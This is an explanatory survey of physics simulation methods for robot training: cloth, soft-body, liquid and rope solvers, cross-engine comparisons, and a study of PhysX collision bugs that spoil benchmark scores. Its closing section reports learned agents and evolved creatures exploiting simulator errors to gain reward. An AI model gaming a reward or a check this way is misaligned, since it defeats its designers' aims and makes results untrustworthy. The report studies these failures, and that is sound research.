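With XPBD, Macklin and colleagues' hanging cloth also behaved similarly at 20, 40, 80 and 160 sweeps, while the older method made it stiffer and more sluggish as the number of sweeps rose. XPBD typically added less than 2% to the computing time. It also estimates forces, which the older method doesn't. In a chain of 20 points, the largest error in the force at the top was 6% after 50 sweeps and 0.5% after 1,000.

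XPBD still handles very stiff materials poorly. If α is zero, it is identical to the old method with k = 1, and cloth stretches when it shouldn't if the solver stops early. Corrections also travel slowly through a large object because each one involves only a few neighbouring points. More sweeps don't always help, since XPBD leaves a term out of the equations of motion to save computation. In *Position-Based Nonlinear Gauss-Seidel for Quasistatic Hyperelasticity*, the remaining error for a soft block stopped shrinking while still well above zero.

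For the same computing time, taking shorter steps often works better than making more sweeps per step. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) simulated a cloth of 150,000 particles draped over a model rabbit. With one step per frame and 30 sweeps, each frame took 12.4 milliseconds and the cloth stretched visibly. With 30 steps per frame and one sweep per step, each frame took 13.5 milliseconds and the cloth stretched much less. The distance gravity moves a point in one step is proportional to the square of the step's length, so a step one thirtieth as long leaves one nine-hundredth of the displacement to correct.

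Shorter time steps also reduce artificial damping, which can make a towel hanging from a robot's hand stop swinging too soon.

### Finite elements

Engineers usually calculate how solids deform with the finite element method. It divides the object into small pieces, often tetrahedra, and works out how much energy each piece stores when something bends or squeezes it. Löschner, Jeske and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing*, give the standard calculation for a tetrahedron with corners x₀ to x₃:

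F = [x₁ − x₀, x₂ − x₀, x₃ − x₀] D⁻¹

D is the same matrix of edges before the deformation, so F describes the change in shape. An element that has become 10% longer has an F of 1.1 in that direction. The material's energy function Ψ converts F into energy per unit of volume. The force on each corner points in the direction that lowers the total energy fastest, and its size is the rate at which the energy falls as the corner moves that way. A 1 cm cube of rubber with a stiffness (Young's modulus) of 1 megapascal needs a stress of 100,000 pascals to stretch by 10%, which is a force of 10 newtons over its face of 1 square centimetre.

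The advantage over position-based methods is that Ψ comes from measurable material properties and smaller elements generally make the result more accurate. But the simulation can't show detail smaller than an element, and the simplest tetrahedra deform uniformly inside. Cutting or tearing an object requires rebuilding the mesh. A coarse mesh also makes thin, stiff cloth resist bending far too much, an artefact called membrane locking. To compensate, developers often make the simulated fabric softer than the real one and add a separate limit on how far it can stretch.

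The time step depends on how fast a disturbance travels through the material. A stress wave in a thin bar moves at

c = √(E / ρ)

where E is the stiffness and ρ the density. For rubber-like material with a stiffness of 1 megapascal and a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, c is about 32 metres per second. An explicit solver calculates each element's next state only from the current state of its neighbours, so information can cross about one element per step. If the wave moves faster than that, the calculation becomes unstable. *Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics* (2010) gives the rule in its simplest form:

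h ≤ element length / c

With 1 cm elements, the time step can be at most about 0.3 milliseconds, which means more than 3,000 steps per simulated second, compared with 200 for the rigid box at 5 milliseconds. Halving the element size in each direction gives eight times as many elements and halves the longest possible step, so the computation increases sixteenfold. Waves travel through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so 1 cm steel elements would need half a million steps per second. A robot's steel gripper hardly deforms when it holds a towel, so treating it as rigid avoids almost all of this computation with almost no loss of accuracy.

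Implicit solvers avoid the limit by looking for positions at the end of the step that balance all the forces there. They can find them by minimising

(x − x̃)ᵀ M (x − x̃) / (2h²) + total elastic energy

The first term is small when the points go to x̃, where they would have coasted without any forces. M contains their masses. The second term is small when the material keeps its shape. The solver can take much longer steps, but each step requires several rounds of calculation. Vertex block descent, a recent method for graphics chips, moves one corner at a time to the best position given its neighbours. A bending beam test in *Vertex Block Descent* (2024) showed that the method needs more rounds for stiffer materials.

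A folded or crumpled towel touches itself in many places. Because the cloth has almost no thickness, two layers can pass through each other between time steps and stay tangled. The incremental potential contact method prevents this by adding an energy that rises towards infinity as the distance between two surfaces approaches zero. It also checks the path of every move for collisions, which takes a lot of computation. Its friction falls to zero as the sliding speed does, so a cloth held in a gripper slowly slips, as objects do with MuJoCo's soft contacts.

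### Liquids as particles or cells

A liquid has no resting shape to return to, so springs and tetrahedra don't suit it. Smoothed particle hydrodynamics, or SPH, represents the liquid as particles that carry mass and push apart when they crowd together. The density at particle i is a weighted sum over its neighbours:

ρᵢ = Σ mⱼ W(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The weight W is largest nearby and falls to zero at a fixed distance. The solver then turns any excess density into pressure, for example with

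pᵢ = (κ ρ₀ / γ) × ((ρᵢ / ρ₀)^γ − 1)

where ρ₀ is the liquid's normal density and κ and γ set how strongly it resists compression. Particles move from high pressure to low, with added forces for gravity and viscosity, the friction within the liquid. Nobody has to track the surface, so a stream can split into drops and merge again in the bowl.

Real water is so hard to compress that sound crosses it at about 1,500 metres per second, which would make the steps tiny. Many SPH programs therefore simulate a softer liquid. *Analysis of the incompressibility constraint in the Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics method* (2011) sets its artificial speed of sound at ten times the speed of the flow or more, which keeps density errors below about 1%. The limit on the time step in *Analysis of the incompressibility constraint in the Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics method* (2011) is then

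h ≤ 0.25 r / (c + u)

with r the smoothing length, which sets how far W reaches, and u the highest speed in the flow. Water that has fallen 5 cm from a bottle moves at about 1 metre per second. If r is 4 millimetres, the step can't exceed 0.09 milliseconds. Other versions of SPH solve an equation for the pressure that keeps the density constant, and only u remains in the limit. Steps of 1 millisecond are then possible, though each takes longer to calculate.

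At the surface, half of the neighbours are missing, so the sum over neighbours gives too low a density. This makes surface tension, which holds drops together and makes water cling to the lip of a cup, hard to simulate. SPH also tends to smooth out small eddies, and it can't represent a film thinner than a particle. In the position-based version, where each particle has the constraint ρᵢ/ρ₀ − 1 = 0, the liquid is springy if the solver makes too few sweeps. Macklin and colleagues saw a pool of 936,000 particles visibly compress under its own weight.

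The alternative, a grid solver, divides space into fixed cells and calculates how much liquid flows between them. A 75 cl bottle contains 750,000 cubic millimetres, so filling it with 2 mm cubic cells takes 93,750 of them, each with a pressure and a velocity. The solver also needs cells wherever the liquid might go. Covering a region 40 cm across in each direction, with room for the bottle and a bowl, takes 8 million cells. Gr solvers run efficiently on graphics chips and handle pressure well, but they blur the surface of the liquid over time.

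### The material point method

Snow, sand and dough hold their shape like solids until something pushes hard enough, and then they flow. The material point method combines particles with a grid to simulate them. Each particle carries its mass, its velocity and the change of shape F from the finite element method. In every step the solver first spreads the particles' mass and momentum over the nearby grid points:

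mass at point i = Σ wᵢₚ mₚ

velocity at point i = Σ wᵢₚ mₚ vₚ / mass at point i

The weight wᵢₚ is larger for particles p closer to the grid point. The solver calculates the forces on the grid, updates the velocities there and uses them to update each particle's F. It then passes the velocities back to the particles, moves them and clears the grid. If a particle deforms beyond a limit set for the material, the excess becomes permanent, which is how a simulated snowball keeps a dent.

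The method handles breaking, merging and very large deformations without a mesh to repair. Different particles can follow different material laws, so one scene can contain both sand and dough. The method loses detail mostly when it transfers motion between the particles and the grid. If two particles near the same grid point move at 1 metre per second in opposite directions, their average velocity is zero, and in the oldest version both particles stop. A later version passes back only the change in velocity, which preserves the motion but adds noise. Newer versions reduce both the lost motion and the noise. Two objects within a grid cell of each other also interact through the grid before they touch, so a simulated pea may stick to the dough beside it.

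### Ropes as chains and as elastic rods

A rope is long and thin, so a simulator can treat it as a line. The common shortcut, according to *DeformX* (2026), is a chain of rigid capsules joined by ball joints, which any rigid-body engine can run. A chain of fifty capsules has 153 degrees of freedom, far fewer than the coarse cloth. It can hang, drag, wrap around posts and collide with other objects.

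A chain with loose joints has no resistance to bending, so it behaves like a necklace. A stiff cable needs a spring at each joint, and the correct stiffness of the spring depends on the length of the links:

joint stiffness = B / link length

where B is the bending stiffness of the real cable. If a designer doubles the number of links to make the rope look smoother and forgets to adjust the springs, the rope becomes half as stiff. Rigid links can't stretch either, and without a further spring the joints ignore twisting. A real cable that someone has twisted may throw itself into a loop when it goes slack.

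Elastic rod models start from the energy of a continuous line. The fullest of them, the Cosserat rod, includes stretching, shearing, bending and twisting. Ropes and cables barely shear or stretch in ordinary use, so many programs keep only the other two terms:

energy = ½ ∫ (B × curvature² + T × twist²) ds

where T is the resistance to twisting and the integral runs along the rope. Chen, Bretl and Pham (2023), in *Accurate Simulation and Parameter Identification of Deformable Linear Objects*, added such a model to MuJoCo. It was more accurate than MuJoCo's own cable model, and they obtained the bending and twisting stiffness by measuring three real cables.

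A well-tuned chain of rigid links can be nearly as good as a full Cosserat solver. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) compares the two, with the chain simulated in MuJoCo, for a slender robot arm that bends along its whole length. With 30 to 50 links, the chain's errors were below 1% both at rest and in motion, and it ran faster than real time. The researchers tested a springy rod whose stiffness they knew, so the result is weaker evidence about a soft, frayed rope, where friction between the strands affects the shape. Neither model includes that friction.

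### Joining a robot to a soft or liquid object

When a robot lifts a cup of water, the cup and the water push on each other. One-way coupling simulates the cup's push on the water but not the water's push on the cup. This takes little compute and is often accurate enough for a heavy arm and a small cup. But the load on the arm is then the same whether the cup is full or empty, so a policy can't learn to judge the contents by weight.

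Two-way coupling returns the force, and this can make the simulation unstable. Suppose a cup of mass m₁ contains water of mass m₂, a hand pushes it with force F, and the engine calculates cup and water in turn. The cup's solver assumes that the water pushes back with force f, so the cup accelerates at (F − f)/m₁. The water's solver then finds that keeping up with the cup requires

new f = m₂ (F − f) / m₁

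Each pass multiplies any error in f by m₂/m₁ and reverses its sign. With 200 grams of water in a 100-gram cup, the error doubles on each pass. Applying only part of each change fixes this. In this example, applying a third gives the correct force in one pass, but in a real scene nobody knows the best fraction beforehand.

Gupta and Rohilla (2026) describe Alloy, an engine from November 2026 that automates these decisions. The user gives each object a shape and a card of material properties, and the engine assigns it to a solver. It simulates a towel as cloth but keeps a steel ruler rigid because the ruler's estimated deformation is within the tolerance on its card. MuJoCo simulates the robots and other rigid bodies. Cloth and soft solids go to a vertex block descent solver, sand and pastes to a material point solver, and liquids to Alloy's own SPH program. For cables, Alloy normally uses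 the old shortcut of simulating them as jointed chains in the rigid-body solver.

To connect a gripper and a towel, Alloy places a copy of the gripper, called a proxy, in the cloth solver with the same position and velocity. The cloth solver calculates the contact between the towel and the proxy, and the engine passes the resulting forces back to the original gripper. By default, each exchange makes two such passes. If a liquid adds more than half the mass of the rigid bodies it touches, the engine repeats the passes until the results on the two sides nearly match, adjusting the fraction of each change that it applies.

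The interval h between exchanges follows from how fast the contact would vibrate:

h ≤ s ω √(m / k)

Here m is the effective mass at the contact, k is its stiffness, ω is a constant that sets the stability limit, and s is a safety factor below 1. If s × ω is 0.5, the mass is 50 grams and the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, the longest stable interval between exchanges is 3.5 milliseconds. Alloy divides its control period by powers of two, so in a 10-millisecond period it would make four exchanges, 2.5 milliseconds apart. If the contact were a hundred times stiffer, it would need 32. A monitor compares the work done across each contact with the energy in the scene, and if the two are out of proportion, the engine repeats the period with shorter intervals.

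Gupta and Rohilla checked the engine against formulas with known answers. Its error was 1.1% for the force of still water on a wall, 0.2% for the sag of a hanging cable, 1.3% for the load at which a column buckles and 0.3% for the stress in a soft solid. These errors are small, but the developers selected the ten checks they published, and the ones with liquids or deformable objects cover only simple loads or states of rest. None involves a splash, a fold or a robot, so they don't measure how accurate the coupling is when a gripper quickly grabs a towel.

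Gupta and Rohilla reported relative speeds. When they increased the number of copies of a scene on one graphics chip from 1 to 64, the total simulated time per real second rose 39-fold for a robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet on a table and 13-fold for a 200 ml pour. The pour probably gained the least because a single copy already uses much of the chip, leaving less capacity to run others in parallel.

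### Scripted substitutes

Designers can often do without any of these solvers by writing a rule for the one effect they need. For floating objects, the rule is Archimedes' law:

upward force = water density × g × submerged volume

A 2 kg box with a base 40 cm square then floats correctly, with 1.25 cm of its height under water. But the water is only a number in a formula, so the box makes no waves, and an open box doesn't fill up and sink when it tips over. Stones dropped into a narrow tube don't raise the water level, so an agent can't use them to bring floating food within reach. A designer can script another rule for the water level and one more for leaks, but only for effects they anticipate.

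Drag formulas have a similar gap. The usual one is

drag = ½ × density × drag coefficient × area × speed²

A flat paddle 10 cm square moving through water at 1 metre per second meets about 6 newtons of resistance, if the drag coefficient is 1.2. This is enough for an agent to learn to row. But the drag formula removes momentum from the paddle without adding any to the water, so no current forms. An agent can't draw a floating toy closer by stirring the water, and a swimmer gains nothing by following in another's wake.

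The simplest rope is a limit on the distance between two points:

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ L

The solver applies no force while the two points are closer than the maximum distance L, and pulls them together when they reach it. An agent attached to a box in this way can learn that it has to walk some distance before the box moves, and that a rope pulls but doesn't push. However, the force always acts along the straight line between the ends, even if a wall stands between them. Because the simulation contains no rope object, the agent can't see the rope, grasp it in the middle, snag it or tie it.

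Nor can this rope wind around a post. For a real rope, each turn multiplies the load that a small force can hold, according to

load = holding force × e^(μ × angle)

With a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 and two full turns of rope, friction multiplies the holding force by 43, so an agent that holds the end with 10 newtons could stop a load of 430 newtons. A chain of capsules can at least approximate this effect, but the distance limit cannot reproduce it.

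### Detail or more practice

When a laboratory has a fixed amount of computing, using more of it for better physics leaves less for training, and the reduction can be large. The 150,000-particle cloth takes 13.5 milliseconds to compute per frame, so at 60 frames per second an hour of computing gives the agent about 74 minutes of simulated time. The 64 by 64 cloth, which was run on an older chip, takes about 1 millisecond per step at 20 sweeps. If each step also covers a sixtieth of a second, an hour of computing gives about 17 hours of simulated time.

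The training runs reported for Alloy suggest how long whole tasks take to train. Coding agents that had never used the engine trained policies with it on a single graphics chip. A four-legged robot learned to walk in 4,096 parallel worlds and succeeded in 95% of test episodes after about 4 minutes of training. Lifting a cable reached about the same success rate in about 15 minutes with 1,024 worlds. For pouring, the agents used 512 worlds, and after 38.5 minutes of training the policy put at least three quarters of the water in the bowl in 92% of episodes. The tasks differ in more than their materials, and each result comes from one run, so the figures can't show how much of the training time is due to simulating water. They do show that training with simulated liquid no longer requires a large cluster, at least for a simple pour.

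Simpler physics takes less compute, so agents can practice in more episodes, and those episodes can vary. If nobody knows how stiff the real towel is, a very accurate simulation with one guessed stiffness can still give the wrong result because the guess is off. A coarse simulation run with fifty different stiffnesses may produce a policy that works for all of them, including the real one. Coarse models also let designers change the room, the objects and the starting positions more often.

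But variety can't supply an effect that the model lacks. For example, a rope modelled only as a distance limit can't catch on a corner, however much the scenes vary. A designer has to decide first which effects the behaviour depends on. An agent that drags a box across open floor by a rope may need only the distance limit, and its computing time is better spent on varied boxes and floors. If the rope has to go around a post, the agent needs at least the chain, even if it then gets far fewer attempts. Threading a stiff cable through a clip also requires modelling bending, and perhaps twisting, with roughly the right stiffness.

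A policy can learn the broad movements in a coarse simulation and then practise for a shorter time in a detailed one. This works best when the coarse simulation is imprecise but still reproduces the basic effect. An agent trained first with scripted water may learn to ignore cups altogether, and would then have to learn pouring from scratch in the slower, detailed simulation.

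## The same task in different physics engines

Running the same task in several physics engines can show whether an engine's shortcuts matter for that task. If a simulated gripper holds a cup in one engine and drops it in another, the outcome depends on the engine, and a policy trained on that outcome may too. Without real-world measurements, though, the comparison can't show which engine is right, and engines that agree may share an error.

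### Five engines in 2015

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) built the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. To keep the models identical, they used only features all five engines had, such as hinge joints, simple round shapes and plain Coulomb friction.

The researchers had no real measurements, so they compared each engine with itself. They first ran it with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond to keep the stepping error very small. Then they lengthened the step and measured how far the bodies strayed from the first run over short periods. An engine can do well on this test and still be unrealistic, since a wrong friction rule can give the same wrong answer at every step length.

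MuJoCo was the most self-consistent engine, but its speed depended on the scene. For a chain of five linked bodies, it ran 243,000 updates per second, against 36,000 for ODE and 6,400 for PhysX. For 27 loose capsules falling on a floor, it was the slowest at 3,600, and ODE was the fastest at 23,700. MuJoCo described a robot by its joint angles, which took few numbers and prevented the joints from coming apart. The other engines mostly stored the position of every body separately, which suited a pile of loose objects. Erez and colleagues concluded that each engine did best on the kind of system its developers had designed it for, which was robots for MuJoCo and games for the others.

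They also had a simulated hand grip a capsule while the arm swung about, and looked for the longest time step at which the hand didn't drop it. This was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. They left out Havok because they couldn't get its joint control to work. With short enough steps, the hand held the capsule in all four engines, so the results differed only because of the step length. At 5 milliseconds, a common choice in robot training, the hand would have held the capsule only in MuJoCo.

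Erez and colleagues acknowledged that they had developed MuJoCo. The engines have changed a great deal since. For example, PhysX and Havok at the time ignored Coriolis forces, which affect how rotating bodies move.

### A shaken gripper and 2,257 dropped objects

MuJoCo came last in a 2026 grasping test by the developers of *GS-Playground*. A simulated Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper held a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it hard in random directions. A trial succeeded if the object stayed in the gripper to the end. Each setting had 90 trials, 30 per shape.

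| Engine | Held at a 2 ms step | Held at a 10 ms step |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Euler integrator | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| MuJoCo, implicit integrator | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| MuJoCo, implicit integrator with NoSlip | 4 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| MuJoCo Warp, for graphics chips | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Isaac Sim | 60 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Genesis | 60 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| MotrixSim on a processor | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
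| MotrixSim on a graphics chip | 90 of 90 | 74 of 90 |

MotrixSim is the developers' own engine, and they chose a test that suits it. Its solver can keep a held object from slipping, whereas MuJoCo's soft contacts let the object creep. The object creeps faster when the arm jerks it, and can then slide out of the fingers.

Soft contacts can't be the whole explanation, because Genesis also uses them and held the object in 60 trials. The collision detection or the settings probably matter too. Oddly, two engines scored exactly 60 at both time steps, perhaps because they always held two of the shapes and dropped the third.

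Nobody repeated the shaking test with a real gripper, which might drop the bottle, so a perfect score isn't evidence of realism. The developers' second test is more informative because Coulomb's law of friction predicts the result. The gripper had to hold a 64-gram cube still with a total grip force of about 7 newtons, which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.09. With 2% more friction than that, MotrixSim held the cube for the full five seconds. MuJoCo dropped it after 0.08 seconds with the Euler integrator and after 2 seconds with a faster version of the implicit integrator. Even with 10% extra friction, MuJoCo didn't hold the cube for the full five seconds.

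The integrator also mattered in an ordinary hold with ample friction. With the Euler integrator, MuJoCo's upward force on the cube was wrong by 1.74 newtons on average, nearly three times the cube's weight. With the fast implicit integrator, the error was 0.00004 newtons, the same as MotrixSim's. On this measure, changing MuJoCo's integrator made far more difference than switching engines.

MuJoCo's opposite results in 2015 and 2026 may be due to the different grippers. The 2015 hand closed around the capsule like a fist, so the fingers kept the capsule from escaping even if it slipped a little. The Panda's two fingers rely on friction alone.

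Both teams chose grasps because grasps are hard to simulate. *RFW-W* (2026) reports an easier test on a much wider range of objects. The researchers dropped 2,257 simulated objects in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim, from three heights and in five orientations, with the same shapes and physical properties in each engine. An object passed in an engine if more than half of its 15 drops stayed within set limits on movement, rotation and overlap. The result was the same in all four engines for 81% of the objects and differed between engines for the other 434.

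MuJoCo and Genesis agreed on 94% of objects, but they calculate contact in similar ways, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. PyBullet and Isaac Sim agreed on 88%, but two engines will often agree by chance when each gives most objects the same verdict. The pair scored 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### False contacts in robot benchmarks

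Robot benchmarks normally count every failed episode against the policy. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found many episodes in which the policy acted correctly but the physics engine then undid the result.

The RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, which runs on PhysX with a 4-millisecond time step, includes a task where a robot has to put a can in a basket. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA lowered the can into the basket and let go. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single time step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. A video of the episode shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happens between two frames.

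Zhou and colleagues wrote a program, SimuGuard, that records every time step and looks for such launches. It flags an object that meets all of these conditions:

- It touched something in the last 40 milliseconds.
- It moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, after a change of at least 0.35 metres per second in one step.
- It travels at least 4 centimetres in the next 240 milliseconds, either flying free or still colliding violently with its container.

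The program then discards events that have an ordinary explanation. If an object has fallen a height Δz, gravity alone can give it a speed of √(2gΔz), so the program keeps the event only if the object moves at more than 1.5 times that speed. It also discards events in which the robot pushed something that carried the object along, such as a basket with bread in it.

Five robotics engineers checked clips from the can task without knowing where the clips came from. They judged 37 of 40 events flagged by the program physically implausible, and none of 20 ordinary events that looked similar. The program was much less reliable on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where 26% and 30% of the flags that people checked were real artefacts.

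In the 99 artefacts on the can task, PhysX calculated a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket, although the can had moved less than a millimetre during that step. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces that supposedly overlapped were typically 15 millimetres apart, so there was no real contact between them.

The cause was one number in the collision detection. PhysX builds the can and the basket from convex pieces and finds the gap between two pieces with a method called GJK, which narrows down the closest points through a series of triangles. A triangle that is almost a straight line makes the calculation unreliable, so PhysX drops one corner and continues with a line. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, does this whenever

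|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so the rule catches every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever its shape. Triangles that small are common when the pieces belong to a thin basket wall. Once PhysX has dropped the corner, the search can stop early at the wrong points, and a later stage then selects the wrong face of a piece. PhysX adds the gap to the thickness of the piece and treats the total as an overlap.

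Version 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which corresponds to 0.06 square millimetres. Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions for 20 false contacts and 4 real ones into PhysX's contact code. The code returned all 24 with the old threshold and only the 4 real ones with the new threshold.

A false overlap does harm only if the engine pushes the objects apart violently. PhysX removes the overlap within one 4-millisecond step, so an object that has to move 21.5 millimetres reaches 5.4 metres per second. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. To compare the engines, the researchers placed the can in 300 positions in and around the basket, most of them with real overlaps, and ran each engine without a robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres.

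| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.8 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, faster correction | 42% | 2.0 m/s | 3.8 cm |

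Extra solver iterations, which users often add for accuracy, nearly doubled the exit speed in PhysX. In a separate test with a 20-millimetre overlap, Bullet pushed the can out at 1.02 metres per second by default, close to MuJoCo's 1.05. Raising Bullet's error correction to 0.8 increased the speed to 10.2 metres per second. Much of the difference between engines therefore comes from their settings.

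The effect on scores came mostly from five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. An artefact appeared in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45. After the researchers changed the threshold in PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, up from 89. A second policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes out of 300. LingBot-VA's score on 39 other tasks barely changed, going from 721 to 719 out of 780.

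Artefacts also produced false successes, since a can that is ejected may land back in the basket. SimuGuard can replay a recorded episode exactly and change one setting just before the artefact. In replays with the separation speed limited to 1 metre per second, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artefact became successes, and 10 of its 19 successes with an artefact became failures.

The error also affected which episodes counted, because RoboTwin skips any starting position from which its scripted demonstration fails. It skipped 22 starting positions on the can task, and the demonstration had an artefact in 16 of them.

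Limiting the separation speed for the whole episode is a flawed repair because it changes the task. On another basket task, it reduced LingBot-VA's successes from 18 to 10 out of 20. Correcting the threshold removed the false contacts without this side effect.

The repair also changed the ranking of five policies. HyVLA ranked first in the original simulation but fourth on a real robot. The ranking in the repaired engine matched the real one. This match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the top four policies scored between 94 and 98 out of 100 in the repaired engine, and a few lucky episodes could have changed their order.

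Zhou and colleagues also found artefacts in other benchmarks. In RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on a graphics chip, one policy had artefacts in 7 of 40 episodes and failed all 7. The graphics-chip code produces false contacts for a different reason, which they haven't fully traced. In LIBERO and RoboCasa, which run on MuJoCo, only 7 of 700 episodes had an artefact, and no object left faster than 1.6 metres per second.

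MuJoCo makes false contacts too. In one LIBERO episode, it calculated an overlap of 243 millimetres between a mug and a microwave plate, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. LIBERO itself mistakenly places objects inside the floor or a table, up to 38 millimetres deep, in 650 of its 2,000 stored starting positions. MuJoCo pushes them out gently enough that they come to rest before the policy acts, and the scores hardly drop. In PhysX, the deeper overlaps might well have thrown the objects across the room.

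### Policies moved to another engine

Researchers also train a policy in one engine and test it in another without further training. Walking robots often lose little performance. *UniLab* (2026) describes policies for the G1 humanoid robot that researchers trained in either MuJoCo or MotrixSim and tested for 100 episodes in each. The policies for walking, a dance and a flip off a wall succeeded every time in both engines. On a shuttle run, the success rate fell from 100% to 92% when policies trained in MotrixSim were tested in MuJoCo, and from 97% to 91% in the other direction. Movements can also become less accurate without the success rate falling. In the wall flip, the policy trained in MuJoCo kept the robot's joints an average of 4.3 centimetres from their intended positions in MuJoCo and 6.2 centimetres in MotrixSim.

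In the shaking test, one of these two engines produced almost no successes and the other produced 90 out of 90. How much the choice of engine matters therefore depends heavily on the task. A walking robot can correct small slips on its next step, but a gripper that has dropped a bottle usually can't recover.

Some failures after a change of engine come from the robot model rather than the contact solver. In *∇Mimic* (2026), humanoid policies fully trained in NablaEngine lost no measurable performance in MuJoCo Warp when both engines used the same robot model and number of solver iterations. But when the researchers turned on collisions between the robot's own limbs, another policy's score dropped from 0.87 to 0.75.

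*SKooP* (2026) gives a similar example for a legged robot trained in Isaac Gym, which by default sets the inertia of the motors' spinning parts to zero. The policy failed in MuJoCo with that value. With a small positive value, none of the reported runs failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately. Without the second test, someone might have blamed the failure on how MuJoCo simulates contact.

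Grasping policies can lose much more performance. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) moved handover policies, which take an object from a person's hand, from Bullet to Isaac Gym. The success rate of GA-DDPG, an existing method, fell below 20% because the gripper missed the object or caught only part of it. The paper's own method kept a higher success rate but also lost some performance, partly because it closed the gripper at the wrong moment.

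A mug-grasping policy did better in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), still approaching and gripping the handle well after moving from PhysX to Newton. But a standard routine handled the lift once the fingers had made contact, so the test didn't cover a policy-controlled lift, where differences in friction could matter more.

Varying the properties that matter for a task during training helps a policy work in a different physics engine. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) trained an excavator policy in Isaac Gym and tested it in a simulator with more accurate soil. The policy succeeded in more than 90% of trials when training had varied those properties, and in fewer than 20% when training had varied only irrelevant ones.

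In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid on 14 movements in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time, then tested it in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The success rate was 52.8% higher than after training in Isaac Sim alone. They argue that varying friction or mass within one engine leaves its contact rules unchanged, so a policy can still come to depend on them.

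Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that training on a mixture of engines narrows the reality gap, assuming that real motion is closer to some blend of the engines than to any single one. *PaletteSim* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this assumption. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim, with an adjustable input that blends the four. For one recorded toss of a real box, the best single engine missed the landing point by 7 millimetres, even after they tried different masses, while a fitted blend missed it by 0.1 millimetres. On recordings they hadn't used for fitting, the blend reduced the prediction error by 8% for box tosses and 20% for walking, compared with the network's best single-engine setting.

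Son and colleagues' blend doesn't model deformable bodies or loose play in a robot's motors, because none of the four engines simulated them in the training data. A test in a fifth engine wouldn't reveal the omission if that engine left them out too.

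## What agents learn from errors and gaps in simulated physics

The false contacts in the basket task spoiled tests of policies that were already trained. If an error like this brings reward during training, the policy learns to cause it.

The expected return J(π) includes only rewards, so if the reward is distance travelled, a metre gained from a collision error counts as much as a metre walked. Exploiting the error is often easier, because walking requires many joints to move in the right order for several seconds, while a collision error may require only one limb in the wrong place for one time step.

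Even very rare errors come up often in training. Suppose random movement triggers an error once in a million steps. With 1,024 copies of a scene, each running at 200 steps per simulated second, the error occurs about once every five simulated seconds. If the error brings reward, training makes the movements that led to it more common.

### Evolved creatures

Some of the earliest cases come from artificial evolution, in which a program tests many random designs, copies the best ones with small changes and repeats. In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to evolve the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of connected blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of this and similar experiments.

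Sims's simulator at first used the simple Euler method, which calculates each new position from the old velocity. Errors accumulated during fast motion, and some swimming creatures exploited them by quickly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A limb swinging on a frictionless spring shows why fast motion matters. At each step of length h, the simple Euler method multiplies the limb's energy by

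1 + (ω h)²

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a 5-millisecond step, a limb that swings once a second gains 22% more energy with each swing. If it twitches ten times a second, its energy grows more than sixfold with each twitch.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different error, in the collision code. When two corners of a creature's body touched each other in a certain way, the engine threw the creature into the air.

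Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

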